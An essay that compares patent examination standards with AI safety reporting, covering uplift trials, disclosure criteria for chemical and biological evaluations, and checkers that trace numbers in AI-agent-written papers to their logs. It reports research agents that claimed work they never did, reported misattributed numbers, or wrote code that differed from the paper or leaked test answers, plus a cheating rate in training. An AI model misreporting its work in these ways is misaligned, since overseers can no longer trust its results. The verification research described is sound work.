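The EPO publishes figures on a larger set, appeals against opposition decisions. They include how often its Boards of Appeal revoke patents that opposition divisions had maintained. In 2025, the Boards did so for lack of novelty in 2.9% of cases and for lack of inventive step in 9.9%. The EPO's *Quality dashboard* gives 2.9% and 10.6% for 2024, as shares of all opposition appeals settled that year under the Boards' 2020 rules of procedure. If the 2025 percentages are calculated the same way, they are shares of 1,969 appeals, and the Boards revoked about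 57 patents for lack of novelty and 195 for lack of inventive step.

Many of those appeals never reached a ruling, often because the party withdrew. The EPO (2026) counts 1,236 opposition appeals decided on the merits in 2025. The two figures are roughly 4.6% and 15.8% of that total.

The EPO takes the low novelty figure as evidence that its examiners and the Boards agree closely on novelty. That may well be true, but neither denominator shows how often the Boards ruled on each question. If they ruled on inventive step 3.4 times as often as on novelty, equal reversal rates would produce the same gap. The office's internal audits of patents about to be granted found wrong assessments in 6.6% of files in 2025, but that figure combines novelty and inventive step, so it doesn't show how often examiners get novelty wrong.

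The reversed cases provide better evidence. The EPO studied the Boards' 2024 revocations for lack of inventive step and found that disagreements were more likely where the reasoning relied on common general knowledge, meaning what practitioners know without looking it up. Joint panels of patent attorneys and EPO experts reviewed 36 opposition decisions and wanted clearer reasoning in some of them about the closest prior art, the technical effect and common general knowledge. Filling in a novelty table doesn't involve choosing a starting point or defining a problem, so two competent people have fewer opportunities to disagree.

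Courts also differ over how to assess inventive step. The Unified Patent Court hears disputes over European patents for a group of EU countries. According to A&O Shearman's *The UPC’s approach to inventive step*, its appeal court has endorsed its own "holistic" approach, although it too asks what the skilled person would have done. Judgements of novelty are probably more stable than judgements of inventive step, but the factor of three in the EPO's figures does not measure how much more stable they are.

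### Language models on the same task

*Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can fill in a feature table. Its dataset, FiNE-Patents, contains 3,658 claims from EPO applications, mostly in computing and communications. Half are original claims that an examiner found not to be new, with the examiner's notes matching their features to passages in an earlier patent. The other half are amended claims that the EPO later granted. The model receives the claim and the closest earlier patent, so it doesn't have to search.

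The model must then find the passages that disclose each feature, identify any new feature, and decide whether the claim is new. The team treated the words that applicants had added before grant as the correct new features. This is a reasonable proxy, though applicants sometimes add words for other reasons. The team scored the first two tasks with F1, a number out of 100 that falls when a model misses right answers or adds wrong ones. The models either handled the whole claim at once or examined each feature separately before giving a verdict.

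| Method | Passages for each feature (F1) | New feature (F1) | Verdict (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, whole claim at once | 19.2 | 44.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, feature by feature | 20.9 | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking), whole claim at once | 14.7 | 38.6 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking), feature by feature | 14.9 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| Small classifier that sees only the claim | – | – | 75.2 |
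| Random guessing | 2.2 | 3.2 | 50.1 |

A classifier that never saw the earlier patent gave the most accurate verdicts. It had apparently learned to recognize the style of amended claims, which contain more words such as "wherein". Combining several answers from the larger Qwen model gave the best language-model result, 70.7%. The same method still scored 67.5% on 278 claims chosen because the classifier got them wrong, so the language model was not relying on that stylistic shortcut.

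Working feature by feature made the models much better at finding what was new but worse at the verdict. This is strange, because the verdict should follow from the table of features. Accumulated errors may partly explain it. The claims have about six features on average. If a model wrongly marks a disclosed feature as missing 10% of the time, and these errors are independent, it will call a fully disclosed six-feature claim new 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). The smaller model fits this pattern, since it called 88.5% of the claims new when only about half were. But the larger model called only 30.2% new, so there must be another cause as well.

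Difficulty finding the passages does not seem to limit the accuracy of the verdict. When the team gave the smaller model the passages that the examiner had cited, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 61.5% in a comparable run with passages the model had found itself.

Lim, Nam and colleagues (2025) included obviousness in *PANORAMA*, for which they collected 8,143 US patent applications from 2015 to 2024. In the hardest of their three tasks, a model receives a claim, the documents the examiner cited and the relevant paragraphs, and must classify the claim as not new, obvious or allowable. Without extra training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of 12 models, with 45.4 compared with 32.3 for random answers. GPT-4o's best score was 34.7. It did much better at picking the examiner's paragraph out of five, scoring 63.3 compared with 27.1 for chance.

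Training on the dataset raised the score of EXAONE, a small model, to 51.7 on the hardest task. Some of that gain could again come from the wording of the claims, since Knappich and colleagues scored 41 on the same task with a simple classifier that used only that wording. The model has to predict the legal ground, but patent professionals who checked 1,874 claims found that 132 of them, about 7%, were labeled with the wrong one.

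All 12 models are now old, and FiNE-Patents tested only models with downloadable weights, so neither study provides much evidence about the strongest current systems. Neither team had people do the same tasks. Both studies suggest that a model can be fairly good at pointing to relevant text and still be unreliable about what the text implies. If an AI agent compares a safety claim with earlier work, its table of passages is likely to be more useful than its verdict, and a person can check the table cell by cell.

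### Help beyond public material

Safety reports often compare a model with a baseline. In biology, the important baseline is what people can already find for themselves, and evaluators call any help beyond that "uplift". In patent terms, a score of zero from Anthropic's reviewers means the model's help was not new.

A feature table could show what is behind such a rating. Suppose a model helps a student whose yeast cultures keep dying, and a reviewer compares its answer with two public sources:

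| Part of the answer | In a textbook? | In a forum post? |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating can kill the culture | Yes | Yes |
| A way to tell overheating from contamination | Yes | No |
| A better setting for this make of incubator | No | Yes |
| A plan that puts the steps in order | No | No |

The table lets a second reviewer dispute one cell instead of the whole rating, and it shows that the ordered plan is the only part that neither source contains. It would also need a column for whether each part is correct, because a false instruction may be new but gives no uplift.

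The patent rule against combining documents works badly here. Under that rule the answer is new because neither source has all four parts, but so is almost any long, personalised answer. Pooling the sources is no better, because finding the documents and realising that they belong together can be most of the help. If a third document supplied the plan, every part would be public, but without the answer the student would still have had to find all three documents and make the connection.

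Inventive step is closer than novelty to what a safety evaluator needs to assess, which is whether the user would have reached the same result with public material alone. But patent law judges obviousness from the position of a "skilled person", a competent practitioner with all the prior art to hand, while the evaluator may be worried about a novice with a search engine and limited time. Advice that is obvious to the practitioner could enable the novice to do something they otherwise couldn't.

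A patent examiner has to imagine what somebody would have done in the past, but an evaluator can also recruit people, give half of them the model and the internet and the other half only the internet, and count how many in each group succeed. For a trial like this, the EPO's case law on comparative tests is more useful than its case law on obviousness. Applicants use comparative tests to show that an invention works better than the closest prior art, and the EPO's *4. The technical problem* collects the Boards' reasons for accepting or rejecting such tests.

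The main rule is that the two sides of a comparison should differ only in the feature under test. If the group with the model in an uplift trial also gets a tutor, the trial can't separate the two effects. Test conditions must also match. In a case about marine coatings, the Board wanted the test panels in the sea at the same place and time of year. An uplift trial that took its control group from a study done two years earlier would have a similar fault, because the internet has changed since then. The comparison must also use a fair representative of the closest prior art. In another case, the Board gave no weight to a comparison with commercial products that the applicant had evidently picked at random. The control group in an uplift trial should likewise have the best public guide available.

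For tests that depend on human judgement, such as how a cosmetic feels, the Boards prefer blind testing by people who had no part in the invention. The equivalent in a safety report would be graders who don't know which group a participant was in and don't work for the developer. The Boards also require enough detail for others to repeat the test, and one Board found a patent owner's results unverifiable because the owner had kept the protocol secret for commercial reasons. A developer may have a better reason for secrecy, since the protocol of a weapons-related trial could itself be dangerous, but outside readers still couldn't check the result.

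The cut-off date for a patent application is fixed, but public material keeps growing and now includes AI models that anyone can download. Suppose 20% of novices complete a task without AI, and four successive models raise this to 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The fourth model adds ten percentage points over its predecessor and forty over public material without AI. The smaller number is relevant to whether releasing this model makes things worse, and the larger one to how much danger there now is. A developer who reports uplift should therefore give the date of the baseline and say whether it includes other models.

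Obviousness has no counterpart for a plain measurement, such as Anthropic's figure of 0.06% for cheating in training. Patent law denies protection to predictable improvements because they would have come anyway, and a monopoly on them would hold others back. Reporting a measurement restricts no one, so predictability is no reason to reject it. A forecast close to 0.06% would even make the figure more believable, as an earlier independent measurement would, while a rate that nobody expected warrants closer checking.

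## What patent examination does not test: whether the invention works

An invention can be new and non-obvious and still not work. Examiners rarely discover this themselves, because they assess documents and don't run experiments. *The Fraud Tainted Cloning Patent* (2014), by the law firm Cohen & Gresser, explains that testing inventions is outside the mandate of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

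A court can order a test of whether an invention works. In 1979, Joseph Newman applied to patent a motor that he said produced more power than it consumed. The USPTO refused, Newman went to court, and the judge made him hand the machine to the National Bureau of Standards for testing. According to New Zealand's patent office, IPONZ, the bureau found that the motor's output was no greater than its input, and Newman got no patent.

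Examiners do not test the invention, so they have to judge from the application whether a skilled person could make it and whether it has a believable use.

### Instructions and a believable use

The first of these requirements is sufficiency of disclosure, or enablement. American courts ask whether following the instructions would take "undue experimentation". In a 1988 case, *In re Wands*, the appeals court listed eight factors to consider:

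- how much experimentation the reader would need to do
- how much guidance the patent gives
- whether it contains working examples
- the nature of the invention
- the state of the prior art
- the level of skill in the field
- how predictable the field is
- how broad the claims are

The inventors in that case had developed a hepatitis B test that used antibodies. They had made 143 promising cell lines and fully tested nine, of which four produced the right kind of antibody. The patent office counted this as four successes in 143, but the court counted it as four in nine because nobody had shown that the other 134 were failures. The court ruled that the patent gave enough guidance.

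Broad claims need more support. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered patents on antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Amgen had described 26 antibodies and two methods for finding others, but it claimed every antibody that bound to certain parts of the protein and blocked it, which could have meant millions. The Court unanimously held that an inventor who claims a whole class has to enable the whole class. Readers may have to do a reasonable amount of testing, but the Court found that Amgen's methods amounted to trial and error and required more than that.

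An inventor can patent an invention without having made it. Freilich and Ouellette (2019) explain in *Science Fiction* that an application needs only enough information for a skilled researcher to find its instructions credible.

The second requirement is utility, which European law calls industrial application. Under the USPTO's *2107 Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement*, a well-established use must be "specific, substantial, and credible". The credibility standard is easy to meet. *Prophetic Patents* (Freilich, 2019) notes that examiners may reject a use that is incredible in light of current knowledge, but not one that might merely be inaccurate. The USPTO calls incredible uses rare, and its examples include a perpetual motion machine and a way to change the taste of food with a magnetic field.

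Reading alone can sometimes show that an invention doesn't work. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Section 4*, part of its manual for examiners, describes a patent on a photo-booth camera whose folded light path was supposed to narrow the depth of field. A hearing officer concluded that the arrangement described could not have that effect. Reading can catch a claim that conflicts with well-understood physics, but it would not reveal that a plausible drug has no effect on patients.

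### Proving an advantage

Sometimes an applicant's case for inventive step depends on how well the invention works. Mixing two known insecticides may be obvious, for example, unless the mixture kills more insects than the two would be expected to kill together. The owner of a European patent on such a mixture relied partly on test data from after the filing date, and in 2023 the EPO's Enlarged Board of Appeal had to decide in case G 2/21 whether that was allowed.

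According to the EPO's *Press Communiqué of 23 March 2023 on decision G 2/21* (2023), the applicant or patent owner must demonstrate that the invention achieves the effect. The Board held that the EPO can't disregard evidence just because it was produced after filing. Lawyers had disagreed about whether the original application must already make the effect "plausible". IPKat (2023) reports that the Board dismissed that word as a catchword. The Board instead asked what a skilled person would understand from the application as filed. An owner can therefore supply better proof of an advantage later, but can't rely on an advantage that the skilled person could not have derived from the original application.

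In the passage of the decision that Just Patent Law (2023) reproduces, the burden of proof applies to effects that someone contests. The patent owner may therefore never have to prove an effect that nobody disputes.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The leading British case on inventions that contradict accepted science is the Patents Court's *Blacklight Power Inc v The Comptroller-General of Patents* (2008). Blacklight had applied to patent a plasma reactor and a laser. Both depended on the "hydrino", a supposed form of hydrogen whose electron has less energy than standard physics allows. The company's evidence included 116 research papers.

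The patent office's hearing officer asked whether the underlying theory was more likely than not to be true. He admitted that he could not judge the physics or experiments as an expert would. To get a more independent view, he set aside the papers involving the theory's inventor, Randell Mills, which left 37. Fifteen of those contained experiments, and most of the fifteen still had some connection with Blacklight or its predecessors. Many reported unexplained heat, but few attributed it to hydrinos. The hearing officer then asked whether physicists accepted the theory, found that practically none did, and refused both applications.

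On appeal, Blacklight conceded that its theory was probably wrong on the evidence so far, but argued that the hearing officer had applied too strict a test. Mr Justice Floyd partly agreed. He said an examiner should first try to decide the facts on the balance of probabilities. If substantial doubt remains, the examiner should ask whether the applicant has a reasonable prospect of winning at a full trial with expert witnesses, and if so, let the application proceed. That prospect has to rest on credible evidence, so the inventor of a perpetual motion machine can't keep an application alive just by promising a working model later.

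The judge called the patent office an "imperfect tribunal of fact". The applicant gets the benefit of a substantial doubt because nobody can remedy a mistaken refusal later, but others can challenge a mistaken grant. He sent the case back. In June 2009 the same hearing officer found no reasonable prospect that the theory was valid and again refused both applications (UK Intellectual Property Office, *BlackLight Power Inc*, 2009).

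In *When AI invents the impossible*, Jaszek (2025) suggests that British examiners could use the same test for AI-generated inventions that conflict with known science. One difficulty is that the hearing officer relied heavily on how physicists had received the theory, which was many years old. A theory that an AI produced last week would have no such record, so examiners would have to rely more on experiments, which they are poorly placed to judge.

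In safety reports, unlike in patent examination, doubt should often count against the claim that a model is safe to release. A developer that wrongly concludes a model is too dangerous can test it further and release it later, but one that wrongly concludes it is safe and publishes the weights can't recall the copies. A reasonable prospect that the safety claim will turn out to be true is therefore too weak a standard.

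### Experiments that nobody carried out

US patents may describe experiments that never took place. Patent lawyers call these prophetic examples, as opposed to working examples, which report real results. Readers usually tell them apart by tense, because applicants may not describe a prophetic example in the past tense.

Freilich and Ouellette reprint a patent example in which a 46-year-old woman with arthritic shoulder pain is injected with botulinum toxin. Her pain largely disappears within a week, and the relief lasts about two to six months. In another example, a chemical synthesis yields 1.8 grams of a product that melts at 183 to 184°C. Both examples are written in the present tense, which suggests that the patient and the product probably did not exist when the applicants filed. Freilich found a patent in which a plant extract shrinks a man's pancreatic tumour, although real experiments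 had shown the compound to be extremely toxic.

Freilich used software to classify examples as prophetic or working, based on their tense, in more than 2.2 million US chemistry and biology patents and applications. About 17% of the six million examples in granted patents were prophetic. Among granted patents with a separate examples section, 24% mixed prophetic and working examples, and another 6% had only prophetic ones. A patent agent checked 100 of the software's classifications and found nine errors. Six were prophetic examples labelled as working and three were the reverse, so the true share may be slightly above 17%.

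Many prophetic examples look like finished research. In a random sample of 1,000, 41% gave detailed results, usually numbers, and another 17% gave vaguer results. The remaining 42% described only a procedure or ingredients.

Freilich also took 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples and, for each one, looked up a scientific publication that cited it. In 99 cases, the publication did not make clear that the patent's experiments were hypothetical. That count may overstate the harm, since a scientist can cite a patent for an idea without relying on its results. One of the citations that Freilich quotes, for example, only mentions chemicals known to be useful in a synthesis.

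Examiners don't seem to pay much attention to whether an example is prophetic. Freilich read the files of 100 patents that had only prophetic examples and had at some point been rejected for lack of enablement or utility. None of the files discussed the prophetic examples. Freilich did not test whether the predictions were accurate. Owners are more likely to abandon patents with more prophetic examples, which might mean that the inventions failed, but owners also abandon patents for commercial reasons.

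Prophetic examples have a legitimate use. Freilich and Ouellette interviewed 26 people who draft patents, and those who used such examples said that inventors lack the time and money to test every variation before filing. An inventor who has made one protein, for instance, may want to cover close variants that should behave the same way. But the drafters agreed that an explicitly labelled prediction would give equally strong protection. Several also saw an advantage in the confusion, because investors might mistake a prediction for a result.

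Freilich and Ouellette therefore proposed a plain label such as "hypothetical experiment". They note that patent offices in Europe, Canada, Japan and China are more sceptical of such examples. The USPTO's *Distinguishing between prophetic and working examples in a patent application* (2021) reminded applicants to distinguish predicted results clearly from actual ones.

Safety reports need the same distinction, and tense is an even worse guide there because an AI agent can convincingly describe, in the past tense, a test it never ran. Developers could mark each result as measured, simulated or predicted, and link the measured ones to the runs that produced them. Simulated results should have their own label because a real experiment can have artificial subjects, like the simulated targets in Anthropic's manipulation test.

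### A patent on discredited cloning research

The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk and his colleagues reported in two *Science* papers that they had made stem cells from cloned human embryos. The journal retracted both papers after investigators found that the team had faked data. In February 2014, the USPTO nevertheless granted a patent with Hwang among the inventors. IPBiz's *US 8,647,872, titled Human embryonic stem cell line prepared by nuclear transfer* (2014) quotes claim 1, which covers a particular stem cell line and requires it to have been made by moving the nucleus of a human body cell into an egg without a nucleus.

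According to Patent Progress' *USPTO Issues Patent to Fraud* (2014), the examiner at first rejected the application because it didn't teach readers how to carry out the cloning technique. In 2013, four years after a South Korean court convicted Hwang of embezzling research funds, he submitted an affidavit declaring that he had done the work and that it was within the ability of an ordinary practitioner. The examiner accepted this and allowed the patent. A lawyer for a technology industry association wrote the post, using the case to argue for patent reform.

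The USPTO knew about the fraud. Medical Xpress' *Patent granted for work done by disgraced Hwang Woo-suk team* (2014) reports that the office said it works on an honour code and can't verify every application. Grens's *Patent Granted for Fraudulent Science* quotes a spokesman as saying that the patent was "definitely not an assertion by the U.S. government" that all of Hwang's claims were accurate. But Hwang's associate Hyun Sang-hwan told a newspaper that the office had acknowledged the team's "technological edge".

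The cell line exists, so Patent Progress slightly oversimplifies when it describes the invention as nonexistent. The applicants deposited a sample in a public collection, as Cohen & Gresser point out, so other people can test it. The doubt is about where the cells came from. In 2007, George Daley's group at Harvard published genetic evidence that they came from an egg that had begun to divide without fertilisation. If so, the cells are not from a clone and do not meet the terms of claim 1. Hwang signed his affidavit about six years after that evidence was published, so the examiner could have questioned the affidavit without a laboratory.

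### Honesty, penalties and AI-written text

The honour code has legal force. Inventors, their patent lawyers and others closely involved in a US application owe the patent office a duty of candour, which includes disclosing information they know to be important to the decision. People who sign declarations acknowledge that a deliberate false statement can lead to a fine or prison. A court that finds an applicant deceived the office can hold the whole patent unenforceable. Freilich notes that describing an imaginary experiment as a real one can be enough for a court to do so.

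The law firm Knobbe Martens writes that a finding that an applicant deceived the patent office can have consequences across a company's patent portfolio, but that such findings are relatively rare because a challenger has to prove both intent and importance. Their rarity could mean that most applicants are honest or that most deceit is too hard to prove.

An AI agent can't take on this duty because it has no patent to lose and can't be prosecuted, so patent offices have kept the responsibility with people. In guidance from April 2024, the US office required a person to sign each submission that needs a signature. Whoever submits a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, and trusting an AI tool to be accurate doesn't count as one. Applicants generally don't have to disclose that they used AI unless its use affects whether they can get the patent. The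 EPO's guidelines likewise make applicants and their representatives responsible for what they file, whether or not AI helped write it.

Knobbe Martens warns that AI tools can misdescribe earlier patents or exaggerate technical differences without any sign of error. A lawyer can catch such errors by reading the cited documents, but nobody could read all of the tens of thousands of transcripts behind Anthropic's September 2026 alignment assessment. A signature on a safety report would mean more if it certified something specific, for example that staff had read 300 randomly chosen transcripts, disagreed with the AI judge about 12 of them, and left no known test run out of the results.

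Penalties for deceit alone would also miss important failures that nobody intended. If an agent makes up a figure and the person who signs the report believes it, the main US penalty for dishonest patent applicants would not apply, because nobody meant to deceive. The duty to make a reasonable inquiry fits this case better because it also covers carelessness. If the report comes from a multi-model system, the duty should fall on the organisation that assembled the system and published the results, since the developer of one of the models may not know how others used its output.

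### Enough detail to repeat a test

The requirement of sufficient disclosure is easier to apply to safety reports. A safety report, like a patent, should tell a competent outsider how to repeat the work. The *Amgen* rule about broad claims also applies. Anthropic's 0.06% cheating rate supports a claim only about the family of coding tasks it comes from. To show that the model rarely cheats in general, Anthropic would need to test it on a much wider range of tasks.

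A standard called STREAM sets out what developers should disclose about one kind of test, chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups, some of which are alternatives for different types of test. Each group includes questions like these:

| Group | What a report should explain |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which results would establish or rule out a dangerous ability? |
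| Test design and scoring | How many questions are there, and who or what grades the answers? |
| Getting the model's best performance | Which version did the developer test, with which safeguards and prompts? |
| Results | How many runs were there, and how uncertain is the score? |
| Comparison | How did human experts do, and how did the developer recruit them? |
| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion? |

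In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because the reports were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria in their overall comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the other seven were not met by any.

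Scores for individual tests were lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The highest score for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. None of the three reports gave a sample question, fully described how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what would have proved its conclusions wrong.

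These gaps can change how a reader interprets a result. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only recall. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models and left out human scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison isn't fair, though, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

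The difference between versions also mattered for o3. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. An outsider who repeated OpenAI's test exactly would probably have confirmed the 59% but missed the improvement, because repeating a test doesn't show whether the test is a good one.

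At least two of the three analysts had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score the reports differently. Two of them normally scored each test independently before all three discussed it, but only one did the initial scoring for Gemini. The analysts also invited the companies to object. Their scores cover reports from spring 2025. Developers have since published much longer reports, which may or may not fill these gaps.

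Some details are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers share them with an independent third party, which can then publicly confirm that the developers followed good practice. Patent law has a similar arrangement for living material that a reader may not be able to reproduce from a written description. The applicant deposits a sample with a recognised collection, as Hwang's team did, and other researchers can obtain it.

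An AI developer could deposit its test questions, prompts, transcripts and scoring code with a government institute, along with access to the exact model version it tested. Approved researchers could then rerun the tests or rescore the original transcripts, even after the developer withdrew the model from public use.

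## Tracing the claims of an AI-written report to their source

Patent examiners read an applicant's account of an experiment but rarely see the laboratory notebook behind it, so they don't check whether each reported number came from the experiment it describes. When AI agents do research on a computer, their code, logs and result files can serve as the notebook. A checker who has those files can trace a number back to the run that produced it, and the recorded link between the two is called the number's provenance.

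Developers often don't release the files needed to trace a report's claims to their source. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, most of them built on language models. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but they had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### A benchmark with the files on record

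*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can carry out research and report it honestly. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished ideas for following up their own papers. One scientist wanted to know how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm could tolerate before its output failed. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, ran its own experiments and wrote a new paper. The instructions required the numbers in that paper to trace to entries in the logs.

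Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, which gave 135 submissions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission against a list of integrity conditions, and only 21 passed by meeting all of them. Astra was also one of the nine agents and wrote 11 of the 21. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four, and the other six agents had no passing submissions. None of the 21 met the scientists' own standard for a successful follow-up.

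A paper failed if it missed a single integrity condition, so the pass rate makes some agents look worse than they were. Opus 5.5 met 90% of the conditions on average but passed only four times out of 15.

Lee and colleagues attributed most failures to papers that claimed work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted the records. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the judge's verdicts condition by condition. The judge most often failed papers for not matching their code (52% of the conditions that checked this) and for numbers it couldn't trace (38%). It almost never found results typed directly into the code (1%). In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training where the log showed 320, or ten random seeds where the agent had run nine.

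### Real numbers from the wrong source

To see what was wrong with the numbers themselves, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 of them by hand, from 18 submissions:

| Label | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A recorded result gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
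| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) came from the wrong source. The share fell to 81% after the team corrected for how it had drawn the sample. One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its new method. Another reported a standard deviation as an error rate.

An invented example shows why such mistakes are hard to catch. Suppose a safety report states that attacks on a new model succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the result files contain these entries:

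| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| New model, attack success rate | 0.112 |
| Old model, attack success rate | 0.047 |
| Seconds per attempt | 4.7 |

The reported attack success rate of 4.7% for the new model is wrong, even though a search for that number finds it twice. The correct rate is 11.2%. In the labelled papers, a check that only searched for the value accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

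The finding that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed is weaker than it looks, because the agents' files hold so many numbers that a wrong one usually matches something by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted reported values to make them wrong, 88% of the shifted values still appeared somewhere in the files, or 72% when they left out bulk data. If agents had made up all 53 unsupported numbers, a similar share might have been counted in the "wrong source" row.

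The kind of match the annotators found is better evidence for misattribution. An agent that reports one seed's result as the average over three, or the baseline's score as its own, has probably confused two real results. A few matches were plainly coincidences, such as an overhead factor of 1.57 that appeared in the files only as a time of 1.57 seconds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't count how many matches were of each type, so the split between misattributed and invented numbers is uncertain. The six numbers in the "not found" row weren't necessarily invented, since an agent may have computed a value and never saved it.

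The labels seem fairly reliable, although both annotators belonged to the team. They agreed on 45 of the 48 claims they both labelled, up from 41 before the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

### Matching a number to a result file

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that uses no AI model. It works like this:

1. It extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, along with the words around it. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years.
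2. It lists the values in the agent's result files with their labels, such as column headings and file names. It ignores the agent's prose and code, because an agent can write a number there without running anything.
3. It finds every listed value that rounds to the number in the paper, and sets aside matches from bulk data.
4. It scores each remaining match by how many words its labels share with the text around the claim.
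5. It repeats the search for ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the real one. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002.
6. It certifies the claim if the best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

The score in step 4 is

shared words ÷ √(all distinct words × words in the claim),

where "all distinct words" counts the claim and the entry together. Identical wording scores 1, and long, generic labels score low because they add many words that the claim lacks.

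One paper reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in an output file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a training setting that scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the claim.

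The decoys help catch coincidental matches. In a file with hundreds of similar results, a wrong value can easily appear next to the right words. If the decoys score as well as the reported value, the match proves little. The team tested this with wrong values that the checker had not used as decoys. The word score alone certified 18.9% of them, and adding the decoy test cut this to 1.3%.

Neither safeguard would catch the invented 4.7% claim. Suppose its key words are "new", "model", "attack", "success" and "rate". The old model's entry shares four of them, and the claim and entry have six distinct words between them, so the score is 4 ÷ √(6 × 5), or 0.73. No decoy matches anything, and the checker certifies the claim. It skips the new model's entry because the value there is different. A checker that looked up "new model, attack success rate" first and then compared the values would find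 the mistake.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers that were real claims, and the annotators judged 78 of those 85 traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On submissions the team drew after fixing the checker's rules, the annotators judged 27 of 29 certified numbers traceable.

The checker's coverage is much lower. The team deliberately oversampled certified claims for labelling, and after correcting for this, it estimates that the checker certifies only 23% of the numbers in a paper. The annotators could trace an estimated 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in the other.

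In a paper with 1,000 numerical claims, the checker would therefore certify about 230, and about 18 of those would be wrong. At the lower of the two estimates, about 440 of the remaining 770 would be traceable, so an editor who deleted every uncertified claim would lose those along with the 330 unsupported ones.

Most of the misses have ordinary causes. When a sentence reports several numbers, many of its words are unrelated to any given one, which lowers the score. In a dense table of similar results, the decoys can match as well as the true value. Sometimes a line in a log scores higher than the correct entry.

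Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the annotators saw and asked it to label the claims. The model recognised 95% of the traceable claims, compared with 49% for the checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them from the wrong source, while the checker accepted seven. Among claims not used to tune the methods, both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. The checker could certify the claims it can, the model could sort the rest, and people could read the doubtful cases.

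The team then ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Astra's figure comes from just four papers because the checker could not finish many of the others.

The AI judge gave Opus 5.5 a high integrity score, yet the checker certified only 14% of the model's numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looked at a few headline figures, which Opus 5.5 reported correctly, and missed problems elsewhere. They haven't confirmed this by hand on a proper sample. If they are right, anyone spot-checking a safety report should check some numbers drawn at random from its tables as well as the summary.

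A certified number can still come from a bad experiment. The checker confirms only that the recorded result and the reported result match.

### A second judge and a different pass rate

The result of 21 passes out of 135 also depends on which model graded the submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them with the same instructions and conditions. It passed 12 on integrity, including seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed. Astra had passed six of the 30, one of which Opus 5.5 failed.

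Each judge was much more consistent with itself than with the others. Astra graded every submission four times and gave the same verdict each time on 90% of the individual conditions. Repeating a judgement with the same model therefore gives little idea of how another judge would decide.

Nobody resolved the disagreements by hand, so the experiment can't show which judge was more accurate or whether a different model makes a better reviewer. It also doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would have passed 42 of the 135, because the team had included extra submissions that Astra had passed, and the two judges ran in different software with different access to files. A safety report that gives a pass rate from an AI judge should at least name the judge and, where possible, give a second judge's pass rate on a sample.

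### Checking a paper against its code

A number can match the logs even if the code that produced it does something other than what the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, a tool that looks for such mismatches. Its AI agents list a paper's claims about methods, data and results, and find the code that is supposed to implement each one. They then run the experiments and compare the results with those the paper reports. They are allowed to repair a broken file path but not to change the method.

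The team audited 96 of 188 AI-generated projects from a research system called AutoSOTA, by hand and with help from Claude. It excluded the other 92, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable. In 28 of the audited projects, the code did not match the paper. Most often, the method in the code differed substantially from the one in the paper, or test answers had leaked into training.

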